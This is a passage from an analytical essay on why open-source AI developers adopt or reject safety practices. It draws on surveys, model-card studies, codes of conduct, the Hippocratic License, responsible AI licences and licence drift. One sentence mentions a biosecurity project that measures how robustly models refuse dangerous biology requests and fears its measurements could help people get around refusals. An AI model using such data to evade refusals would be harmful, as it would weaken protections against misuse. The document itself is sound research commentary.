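Shared tools should be much easier to promote when they address implementation problems. A developer whose model files might contain malicious code wants that problem solved as much as any safety researcher does, so inertia is the only obstacle to adopting a safer file format. For a pornography filter, another obstacle is the belief that developers have no business limiting use. The worked example of 10,000 projects separated careless developers from hostile ones, but the deepfake leaders were neither. They were careful people who disapproved of the harm and still rejected the tool.

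Companies also have more say over who uses their software than open-source projects do. Google could end its work on drone imagery for the American military by declining to renew a contract, but the deepfake project had no contracts to cancel. The first step in TensorFlow's guide to responsible AI is to ask whom the software is for, which the maintainers of a general library can hardly answer. People who build applications on top of such libraries can answer more easily because they usually know who their users are.

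### Developers who build on other people's models

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these application builders. They left "AI safety" undefined and asked what worried people at each stage of development, then turned the answers into questions for a survey of 86 others. They also sorted all 874 reports then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

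The next table compares what survey respondents called "very important" or "extremely important" with what went wrong in the incidents in the database. One incident can count under several headings.

| Concern | Respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 97% | 7.6% |
| Content of pre-training data | 96% | 0.5% |
| Leaks of private data by the model | 87% | 2% |
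| Reliability of the model | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |
| Storage and handling of data | 84% | 3.1% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |

Fine-tuning data, the examples a developer uses to adapt a model, ranked first on the developers' list but near the bottom of the incident list. This doesn't prove that developers worry about the wrong things. People who report incidents see what a product did, and may notice biased training data only as biased output. The database also includes self-driving cars and other systems that these developers didn't work on. The difference on misuse is harder to explain, because users can see misuse. Only six of the 18 interviewees raised irresponsible or unintended use, and survey respondents rated it least important on average, but it appeared in almost a third of incidents.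 In a typical case, people relied on an AI system for a decision that needed a human check, such as whom to lay off.

### Strong concern and patchier practice

Gao and colleagues then asked how often people took various precautions, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Ensuring the quality of datasets scored highest, at 3.25, so developers' reported practice was fairly strong on the subject that worried them most. Testing a model's safety averaged 3.07, documentation 2.93 and collecting users' safety feedback 2.86. Respondents said they tested more for bad model behaviour (3.22) than for misuse (2.94).

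Safety practice seems weakest when developers choose a model. Only five of the 18 interviewees described looking into a model's risks, and three described examining the data behind it. Eight trusted the reputation of the company that supplied it. That trust would make developers more likely to keep a well-known supplier's defaults, whether safe or unsafe. But the finding rests on the interviews alone, because the survey covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. An interviewee who checked a model but forgot to mention it would be indistinguishable from one who never checked.

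The averages also don't show how thorough the work was. Fourteen interviewees tested their models for safety, but one of them described picking some questions at random and seeing whether the answers were safe. Another used automatic scoring to pick out doubtful answers for human reviewers. Both could truthfully say in a survey that they test their models. Similarly, disclaimers would count as documentation, but one interviewee described them as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

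Some of the difficulties they reported look like jobs for shared tools:

- **Tests.** 85% of respondents agreed that evaluation methods and benchmarks were lacking. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one interviewee said. Another found that public benchmarks often didn't match the project's subject, and a third had to rewrite American questions for another culture. A test suite that accepts a developer's own questions would probably help more than another fixed benchmark.
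- **Monitoring.** 85% also agreed that they lacked systems for watching a model after launch. Seven interviewees monitored what went in and came out, and one wanted a dashboard that would reveal problems before users complained. The programs that run models could include this, although recording people's prompts creates a privacy risk.
- **Documentation.** Poor documentation of models and datasets tied for the highest difficulty score, 4.26 out of 5. Gao and colleagues recommend model-card templates. The respondents' own record on documentation was one of the weaker ones, so some of them are probably creating the same difficulty for others.
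- **Feedback.** 12.8% of respondents never collected users' reports of safety problems. A ready-made reporting form could fix the easiest part, but somebody would still have to read the reports.
- **Guidance.** 79% had trouble interpreting safety policies. One interviewee complained about a rule against "untrusted" third-party libraries that didn't define the word. Gao and colleagues propose a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, along with a lightweight, automated certificate.

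Lack of staff tied with poor documentation at 4.26. Tools can save work, but a small team won't gain much from more safety test results if nobody on it understands them. The idea that safety makes products worse had the least support, with 64% agreeing and 14% disagreeing, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to offer these developers a tool.

These findings don't confirm that developers care about safety and only lack the means to act on it. Gao and colleagues asked what made it difficult to handle safety concerns, which assumes that people were trying to, and their list of difficulties had no statement such as "this isn't my job". The deepfake members, who could answer in their own words, said something close to that.

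These respondents also don't represent open-source developers very well. Three of the 18 interviewees worked in open-source projects. To find interviewees on Hugging Face, the researchers approached paying subscribers and members of large company or non-profit accounts, and left out accounts labelled as communities or universities. They recruited survey respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and required them to have jobs in information technology. Some of the 86 survey respondents may also work on open-source software, but the researchers don't report how many. An independent developer who adapts models, such as DavidAU, had little chance of being in either group.

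The difference probably matters because employers add rules, while hobbyists may not have even informal ones. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement to keep devices holding sensitive data in the office.

### Maintainers short of time

A maintainer often has to approve a tool before it reaches anyone else. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, published its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, sponsored by the software company Red Hat. The survey covered 234 contributors and maintainers, and was open to people from any kind of open-source project, whether or not they used AI.

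Since generative AI took off, 59% of maintainers have seen contributions increase, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", meaning low-quality work generated with AI. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that the 25% figure is based on estimates from 111 people, not a count of pull requests.

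The defaults of these large projects would reach the most users, and their maintainers seem to be under the most pressure. Rudra reports that 64% of them said reviews now take longer. Their most common worry was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%), though a gap that small could come down to a few people. Carter explains in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that reviewers increasingly receive code that looks clean at first but doesn't fit the project's design or lacks proper tests.

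Persuading a few maintainers may still be easier than persuading thousands of developers, but it has become harder. A pull request from an unknown safety researcher now joins a queue in which perhaps a third of the submissions are junk, and accepting it would give a tired maintainer more code to look after. The same pressure could make maintainers more open to help with reviewing. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that three in four maintainers already use AI tools to vet contributions, usually to summarise changes or look for logic errors. A safety check would have a better chance of being adopted if it also shortened reviews.

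Many projects still have no policy on contributions made with AI. Of the 119 respondents who answered the question about policy, 35% said their project formally allowed such contributions and 10% said it banned them. Another 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way to verify AI-assisted work. Zorz says that where there are no written rules, maintainers read the code themselves or trust contributors they already know. It would therefore help an outsider to fix a few ordinary bugs before proposing a new default.

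Personal contact matters to maintainers for other reasons too. Fifteen of them discussed AI and open source for more than two hours at the EuroPython conference in 2026, and Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that they kept returning to the loss of human connection. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers thought AI made it easier for newcomers to contribute, but only 13% thought it had improved trust within their community.

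The quality of AI-assisted security reports can improve. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, said in 2025 that the project was overwhelmed by AI slop in the security reports it received. By April 2026, according to Zorz, he said the slop had stopped and curl was receiving more and more good reports, almost all of them written with AI's help. This is one project, and the reports were about bugs that its maintainers already wanted to fix.

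### Answers and conduct

Contributors describe their AI-assisted work more favorably than maintainers do. In the Linux Foundation survey, six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. About one in five said they never disclose their use of AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the cases that maintainers had flagged as slop.

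Both sets of figures could be accurate. The Linux Foundation and its partners recruited respondents through newsletters and social media, and someone who sends careless code to projects they hardly know is unlikely to subscribe. Maintainers can also be wrong about what counts as slop. Vanderose found that most maintainers gave no reason for their decision, and that some of the reasons given were only "looks AI to me". The flagged pull requests mostly added code, as a new safety feature usually does, so maintainers could easily mistake an honest helper for the people they are trying to keep out.

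Non-response also affects the other studies. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people on Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, plus five people from their own professional network. A developer who finds AI safety tiresome probably won't spend an hour discussing it, even for the $20 the researchers offered.

Another problem with questions about importance is that respondents can give a high rating without giving anything up. When 97% of people call something very or extremely important, their answers don't show who would spend a week on it and who would spend a minute. Asking what they would give up, such as two days before a launch or a tenth of a model's speed, would be more informative.

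Self-reports are especially poor at measuring the effects of safe defaults. A developer can describe a test she chose to run, but she may never have noticed that her library refuses unsafe files, in which case she can't report the risk it helped her avoid.

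## What repositories show about documentation

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with self-reports by studying what developers publish. Model cards are the best-studied case because they are a voluntary ethical practice that spread through one platform's tools. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Hugging Face models with a card rose from about two-fifths to two-thirds. But software generated part of many of these cards, and the larger studies found little in them about what could go wrong.

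### How cards became part of the site

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* traces model cards to a Google research paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell later co-wrote Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), which came with a new template and a tool for making cards without programming.

Model cards are optional, and Hugging Face tells developers they can leave sections out. But the company has made cards prominent on its site. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the site treats a repository's README file as its card and shows it on the model's page. Visitors can filter their searches using the labels at the top of the file, which give the model's licence, language, task and training datasets.

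A developer who wants people to find her model therefore has a selfish reason to fill in the labels, but not to describe the model's weaknesses. One safety label, "not for all audiences", even works against her because it makes visitors click through a warning before they can read the card.

Software writes some of the documentation. When developers upload a model with the Transformers library, the upload function automatically adds training settings and results to the model card. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* mentions a button that fills a new card with placeholders, and suggests that people who use a coding agent let it handle the upload, card and labels.

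### Cards in October 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories listed on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had model cards, although the paper's text also gives the share as 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face.

Popular models often come from companies and universities with staff to document them, so that last figure doesn't show that the cards attracted the users. To test whether cards do attract users, the researchers also added them to 42 models.

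Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, appearing in 39% of their cards. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

Liang and colleagues found these sections by searching for keywords in headings and text, so they may have missed weaknesses that developers described in unusual words. They probably didn't miss enough to close the gap of more than 50 percentage points between the training and limitations sections.

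The gap was also growing. After adjusting for the type of model, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by about 0.3. The researchers interpret this as increasing reluctance to discuss limitations. Another possible explanation is that newcomers wrote less complete cards. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the share with a limitations section could fall quickly even if no individual developer became less candid.

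Limitations are also harder to write about. For its *User Studies*, Hugging Face asked eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, which parts of a card were easiest to write. They agreed that uses, limitations and risks were the hardest. A developer can copy her training settings from a file, but to describe limitations she has to look for failures and then disclose them.

### Sections written by software

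Software, rather than developers, generated most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 (84.8%) came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and generate part of its card, and the wording matched the tools' templates exactly. The researchers welcome the automation because they think that seeing an emissions figure makes developers more aware of the environmental impact of training.

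That may be true, but the 542 sections don't show that developers had come to think they ought to report emissions, because people who used these tools got the section without asking for it, and some may never have read it. The other 31,569 cards are a better test, and only 97 of them, about 3 in 1,000, had an environmental section. The tools had increased the number of disclosures more than sixfold, but few developers who didn't use them had followed the example.

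There is little sign that a reporting norm has developed with more time. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, searched the records of 97,940 models and found energy consumption figures in 19 of them. Their software may have missed figures that developers reported in another form, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the true number is probably higher.

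For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a norm has formed. An emissions figure is just as useful to a reader if the developer never thought about it, and a tool that measures the training run may be more accurate than she would be. The same is true of training settings and the name of the original model. Automatic sections work well for anyone who mainly wants this information published, and the main concern is that developers may switch to a tool that doesn't write them.

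A tool that trains a model can't document how the model will fail in a hospital or a school. After its user study, Hugging Face began offering ready-made text for the model card section on bias, risks and limitations, based on the type of model. It says this led people to create more cards, but gives no figures. The text gives beginners a starting point, but if they leave it unchanged, their limitations section won't be specific to their models, because it was written before those models existed.

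By 2025, automatically generated documentation was common among adapted models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a model card. On average, an original model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model adapted from it. Around 30% of adapted models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared on retrained models but not on merged or compressed ones, so Laufer and colleagues think they come from retraining software.

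A short model card is sometimes enough. Someone who only compresses a model can reasonably refer readers to the original card for most of the details. But if someone retrains the model, the original card's safety results no longer apply. Only the person who retrained it knows what changed, so the tool can't fill in that part of the card.

Some automatically generated model cards contain almost nothing. In one on Hugging Face, the developer, licence and language fields all read "[More Information Needed]", but anyone counting files would still count it as a card. Newer tools may produce cards that are harder to recognise as empty. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is about having a language model write the card, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph on bias even if nobody has tested the model for bias.

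### What developers write about ethics

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) closely read the ethical parts of model documents for *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. They collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, used keywords to find those that discussed ethics, and removed near-identical passages, which left 265 documents for analysis. The share of the original documents that discussed ethics could be higher than 11%, because many of those removed were copies of one another. The copying is also a reason to doubt the documents' accuracy, since two different models are unlikely to have exactly the same ethical problems.

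Developers described problems more often than remedies. About 49% of the 265 documents discussed risks in how the model behaved, most often biased output, while 28% gave advice to people building on the model. The advice was typically to run safety tests suited to the application, without specifying which ones. Gao and colleagues judged only about a third of the advice specific enough to act on, so roughly one document in ten contained usable advice.

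The descriptions of risk also lacked detail. Of the documents that discussed risky behaviour, 75% mentioned it only briefly, 19% gave examples and 6% gave test results. In 21 cards, the developers kept the template's ethics headings and left "More information needed" underneath.

A few developers did much better. The card for ALBERT, a language model, includes code that shows how the model's predictions differ for men and women. The developers of Bark, which generates speech, released a classifier that detects audio made with it. An application builder can use both immediately. The most helpful addition to a card template might therefore be a link to a test that developers can run, with a space for the result.

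More recent cards may cover safety more often. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. They don't explain how they chose the cards, and if they favoured well-known models, the figures would be much higher than for the site as a whole.

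Mamirov and colleagues also counted 947 different section names in those 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. The template has not standardised what people write, which makes cards harder to compare and makes it harder to build a tool that warns application builders about a model's known problems.

### Measurements from 2026

The October 2022 figures date from when the site had at most a fortieth of the models it has now. In the largest recent study, Erfan and colleagues took models with more than 100 downloads and used an open-source program to turn each repository into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a model's components and documentation. The program found a licence for 73% of models, information about datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%.

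Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. Checking only whether the field was filled in would have given near-perfect results.

The program found no statement of intended use for any model, although people who read model cards by hand find many. It may also have missed many limitations sections.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) used human readers instead. Four people checked the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment-analysis models, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. The next table shows the paper's result alongside the others.

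| Study | Models or cards examined | What the researchers looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | Anything on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |

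The first and last rows show similar percentages four years apart, but with different denominators. The 2022 figure leaves out models without cards. With those included, about 7% of all models had a limitations section, which would make 16.7% a big improvement. However, the 2026 study left out models with few downloads, and popular models already had better cards than the rest in 2022. We can't tell from these two studies whether documentation of limitations has improved.

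The 4% is so low partly because most of the 500 models in the sample had hardly any users. The top 100 sentiment models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads in their category. The missing documentation does little harm for the models that nobody runs.

Two other results from 2026 suggest which developers write fuller model cards. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations for 49% of models that had both a linked research paper and a named dataset, but for only 7% of models with neither. Academic habits and the larger staffs of established laboratories may each explain some of this difference. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. This gives developers who want more downloads a reason to add code examples.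 But none of the 31 features the researchers measured was a section on limitations or risks, so the study doesn't show whether candour about risks helps or hurts.

### From documents to conduct

Even a perfect count of limitations sections wouldn't show how careful developers had been, because someone else may have written those sections. When Gao and colleagues searched for the word "disclaimer", they kept finding notes that Hugging Face's team had written the card instead of the model's developers. An author may also include a warning mainly to avoid blame.

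A card can also be wrong. Kadasi and colleagues ran the sentiment models themselves and concluded that about 88% of the models' authors had overstated performance. Accuracy is fairly easy to check, and fewer people check claims about safety, so those claims seem unlikely to be more reliable. Gao and colleagues, who didn't test any models, advise developers not to rely on documentation alone when assessing ethical risks.

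Missing documentation is also weak evidence of carelessness, because a developer may have tested a model thoroughly and published the results in a paper. Almost a third of the documents that Gao and colleagues analysed referred readers elsewhere for more on ethics.

The counts also don't show whether anyone reads the cards. Programs download models without displaying the card, so a model can have a million downloads and a card that few people have seen. Few of the application builders in the previous section described looking into a model's risks before choosing it, though more might do so if the cards were more informative.

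Researchers could learn more about what developers do by comparing model cards with the models they describe, as Kadasi and colleagues did for accuracy. They could also use the edit history Hugging Face keeps for every card. If a user reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice, researchers can check whether the developer added a warning that week, a year later or never. Mamirov and colleagues say that developers rarely update their documentation, even after major changes to a model.

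## What happens to codes of conduct, ethical licences and built-in restrictions

Adopting a code of conduct or an ethical licence means accepting a rule, which is a bigger commitment than describing a model in a model card. Coraline Ada Ehmke, an engineer and activist, started two of the best-known examples. Her Contributor Covenant sets standards for behaviour inside a project and is reportedly used by more than 100,000 projects and communities. Her Hippocratic License, which forbids people to use software to violate human rights, has spread much less. Tens of thousands of models carry responsible AI licences (RAILs), which also restrict users, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying that developers accept rules for one another but not for their users. However, most of the applications built on those models show no trace of the restrictions.

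### The Contributor Covenant

The Contributor Covenant, which Ehmke wrote in 2014, is a template that a project copies into its repository. It describes how contributors should treat one another and what happens when they don't. According to its website, it has over a hundred thousand adopters. The Organization for Ethical Source (2025), the non-profit that now maintains it, says they include Linux and nine of the ten largest open-source projects. These figures come from the organization itself, but they are plausible. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adoption*, found codes of conduct of all kinds in 158,735 GitHub repositories, after leaving out projects that had attracted no public interest.

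Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who supports the Contributor Covenant, says Ehmke faced sometimes overwhelming opposition to its adoption, along with abuse and harassment that never stopped. In Sun and colleagues' summary of the objections, many contributors thought a project should judge people only on the merit of their work, some saw efforts at inclusion as politics, and others feared that maintainers would use a code to silence critics. In response, the Contributor Covenant site states that equal treatment is not a partisan demand and that maintainers have little to gain from being harsh to their own members, though the second point won't reassure someone who has already fallen out with a maintainer.

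Codes of conduct are the most successful rule in open source, partly because GitHub's tools made them easier to adopt. GitHub's *New community tools* (2017) announced a simpler way to add a code of conduct and a checklist that compares a project with recommended standards. Sun and colleagues think GitHub's template helped make codes a norm. In one group of 101 mostly long-lived projects, adoptions rose sharply in 2017 and 2018, to 20 a year.

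The effects of these codes are harder to establish. More than three-quarters of the repositories never changed their code of conduct after adding it, which suggests that many maintainers treat it as a formality. Sun and colleagues compared adopters with projects that had no code of conduct but were similar in age, size and recent growth and used the same programming language. Adopters gained roughly 8% more new contributors than the comparison projects over the following three months, and roughly 11% more over a year. They also lost about 4% more existing contributors in the first three months, with no clear difference after that. The matching can't completely rule out that projects adopted a code just as they started recruiting. The study also didn't measure whether people behaved better.

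Schneider offers an anecdote about his mailing list of several hundred activists, which had spent weeks dealing with one member's misbehaviour. After the list adopted the Covenant, its members settled the next dispute in a week.

A code of conduct's effect depends largely on whether anyone enforces it. AIGA Eye on Design quotes Ehmke as saying that a code without an enforcement strategy is worse than no code at all. *A Bot-based Approach to Manage Codes of Conduct in Open-Source Projects* (2025) says enforcement is still limited and proposes software that would monitor discussions. Before adopting version 3 of the Covenant in April, the project behind Django, a popular framework for building websites, set up a process for changing its code in February and revised its enforcement manual and reporting guidelines in March (Django, 2026).

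### The Hippocratic License

Ehmke created the Hippocratic License in 2019. It lets people use and change software as long as they don't use it to violate human rights. According to Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*, the current version now lets developers add optional modules for causes they care about, and people harmed by a violation can seek relief themselves instead of waiting for the developer to act.

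There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of adopters. *‘Ethical Source’*, part of The Turing Way handbook for researchers, calls the uptake of such licences "relatively limited". The licence's GitHub repository had 295 stars in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, but stars are a rough sign of interest and weak evidence of use.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a project that measures how robustly AI models refuse dangerous requests about biology, recently adopted the Hippocratic License with 13 modules, including one against military uses. Its developers believe it is the first biosecurity AI project to do so. They worried that someone could use its measurements to get around refusals, and permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, would give them no remedy. The Hippocratic License might, but they would have to find the person and show that the use broke the licence's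 human-rights terms.

Lawyers have found those terms hard to apply. Version 2.0 of the Hippocratic License relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes everyone's right to rest and leisure. The blog post *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020) asks how a software user could comply with that right, and whether a government office required to reject same-sex couples could use the software to process marriage applications. Version 3.0 answers part of this criticism by setting out its own list of standards.

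The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that a company that puts the software in a product for customers could break the licence because of something a customer does. Better drafting may not solve this problem, and the firm thought the uncertainty could delay or prevent adoption by businesses.

### The dispute over use restrictions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) and the free-software movement both reject ethical licences, for somewhat different reasons. OSI wants businesses to be able to use any open-source program without checking whether its author approves of their industry. On the free-software side, Richard Stallman objects on principle to developers having power over what users do. He also thinks restrictions would fail in practice, since a state willing to torture people will ignore a software licence. And if every author banned whatever they disliked, a system assembled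 from hundreds of programs would carry hundreds of different bans.

The Organization for Ethical Source concedes that the Hippocratic License doesn't meet OSI's definition of open source and says this is deliberate. In the announcement of version 3.0, Ehmke argues that Freedom 0 rests on the premise that technology is neutral, which she thinks is no longer credible when governments, armies and giant companies rely on open source. Her talk *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* asks whether the excuses that Widder and colleagues heard from deepfake developers are "comforting fictions". The blog post *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) says that people tend to mistake the world they first encountered for the natural order, and gives today's definition of a real licence as an example.

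Supporters of RAILs make a more practical case. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, argue that legislation is slow and has to be general, while a developer knows a particular model's weaknesses. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be fine for reading a menu but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer can say so in the licence on the day of release.

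These replies answer the objection of principle better than the practical objections. Stallman's point about torturers still stands, though a licence might restrain a company that has a legal department and a reputation to protect. But cautious companies are also the most likely to avoid a vaguely worded licence, even when their plans are harmless. Stallman's worry about a multitude of bans has also partly come true. McDuff and colleagues compared seven responsible AI licences, found that they differed in important ways, and called for standardisation to avoid confusing users.

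### What a RAIL says

A RAIL grants permissions, lists forbidden uses, and requires anyone who passes on the material, or something derived from it, to include the same list. Its terms therefore continue to apply to copies and derivatives, as the GPL's do.

The name "OpenRAIL" means the licence restricts only behaviour and otherwise lets people use, change and share the material freely. A RAIL that allows only research, such as one written for academic publications, doesn't qualify.

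McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from the seven licences into 22 kinds. Nearly all the licences covered lawbreaking, discrimination and disinformation, and most covered privacy. Health and military clauses were less consistent. The table gives examples.

| Subject | Forbidden uses | Exceptions in some licences |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Breaking any national or international law | None |
| Discrimination | Treating people worse because of legally protected characteristics; predicting that someone will commit a crime | None |
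| Disinformation | Spreading verifiably false information to cause harm; imitating a real person | The person has consented |
| Privacy | Spreading personal information that could harm someone | None |
| Health | Giving medical advice | An accredited system, or supervision by a medical professional |
| Military | Building or deploying weapons | None |

Some of these clauses add little because they prohibit uses that are already illegal. The clauses on crime prediction and medical advice may do more, because they cover uses that are legal in many places. Applying them also requires judgement, since a chatbot that tells someone with a headache to drink water is arguably giving medical advice.

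BigScience was the first large test of how such a licence could fit into a project. Between May 2021 and July 2022, more than 1,000 volunteer researchers worked on it and trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains that the volunteers first agreed on an ethical charter. Nobody can enforce a charter in court, so they turned some of its values into conditions in a licence. The model card described what BLOOM could and couldn't do, which helped the drafters decide what to restrict. The licence forbids, among other things, using BLOOM to predict whether someone will commit fraud.

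BigCode, a later collaboration, built StarCoder, a model that writes code. StarCoder's OpenRAIL licence has many of the same restrictions and also forbids using the model to generate malware, a risk that matters more for a model that writes programs.

### Who adopted RAILs, and why

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found them on 209 Hugging Face model repositories in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then, RAILs covered 24% of the repositories that stated a licence, second only to Apache. They ranked fourth by downloads, so they were less common among the most popular models.

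The number of models with these licences seems to have grown more slowly than the rest of the site. In April 2025, another research team counted 114,797 models under machine-learning licences, a broader group that includes Meta's Llama licences. This was about 19% of the licensed models it counted, compared with 26% for RAILs and the Llama 2 licence together in January 2024. The two teams didn't count in exactly the same way, but the number of models with such licences appears to have more than doubled while their share fell.

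McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers for half an hour each about why they chose these licences. All four had released language, code, vision or robotics projects under a responsible AI licence, and they had an average of 18 years' experience. They wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, which ordinary open-source licences didn't address. One of them, a roboticist, wanted terms against destroying property or hurting people, which other licences didn't include.

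They found the legal work difficult. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources to do it. Another had decided against modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell one version from another. They liked the idea of a tick-box questionnaire that would produce a licence, and McDuff and colleagues designed a prototype.

The interviews show why a few experienced people chose RAILs. The researchers spoke only to adopters, so the interviews provide no evidence about developers who considered a RAIL and rejected it. Some of the researchers also belong to the initiative that promotes RAILs.

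### Rules for members and rules for users

The contrast between Ehmke's two projects fits the idea that developers accept rules for members more readily than limits on users. So does the deepfake project, which banned talk of pornography from its forum but rejected a filter, partly because its leaders thought restrictions were futile. The *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017) reports that 57% of contributors surveyed said it was important for a project to have a code of conduct, while 6% said it was important not to have one.

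The Covenant and the Hippocratic License also differ in other ways. GitHub helps maintainers add a code of conduct, but it didn't offer the Hippocratic License to people setting up a repository. A maintainer can add a code in one commit and delete it in another, whereas changing a licence may require the consent of everyone who contributed. In the same survey, 88% of contributors said it was important for a project to have a licence. A project that switches to the Hippocratic License no longer counts as open source under OSI's definition and may lose some corporate users, while adopting the Covenant has neither effect.

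RAILs are the best evidence against the simple explanation, since they limit users and spread anyway. But not all of the 41,700 repositories reflect a decision to limit users. McDuff and colleagues attribute the largest group, models that turn text into images, to Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under a RAIL. Anyone who published an adapted version had to keep the restrictions, whether or not they approved of them. Developers of AI models were also less attached to Freedom 0 than projects that had used the GPL for years.

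A better explanation may be that developers accept a rule if it takes little effort to adopt and doesn't make them give up anything they value. It probably also helps if they can enforce it themselves. A maintainer who bans someone from a forum sees the result immediately, but has no comparable way to stop a stranger from misusing a program on a private computer.

### Licence drift

A RAIL works only if its restrictions reach the people who use the model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what they call licence drift, the loss of licence terms as material passes from datasets to models and then to applications.

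They started with licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them, and analysed the code to check that each program loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories. Finally, they scanned each repository's licence files and compared the result with the model's licence.

Only 0.4% of the links from a model with a machine-learning licence led to an application with the same kind of licence. Jewitt and colleagues judged that 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 85% of these cases, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence.

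The 35.5% depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' legal assumption that an application must reproduce the model's restrictions even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't cover such restrictions, to the same links, the figure fell to 3.2%. Many applications also don't contain a copy of the model. They only name it, and download it from Hugging Face when somebody runs them. A court might decide that the developer of such an application never passed the model on and so had no duty to repeat its terms.

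Either way, someone who finds the application on GitHub sees a licence that permits nearly everything, and may never learn that the model inside it comes with a ban on medical advice.

The team's follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It traced 232,270 chains that each ran from a dataset through a model to an application. Among chains in which every licence was known, machine-learning licences survived 56% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and stated a licence, 314 had dropped the model's restrictions. The chains include only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether licences survive more or less often among the other 93%.

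*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a third paper from the same group, suggests that most application builders overlook ethical restrictions rather than reject them. Permissive licences require very little, mainly that people who pass on the work keep the licence text and the author's copyright notice, and hardly anyone objects to this on principle. Yet the paper found that when a model had properly supplied its notice, only 5.75% of applications kept it. Developers who drop a simple credit notice would probably also drop a list of banned uses without reading it.

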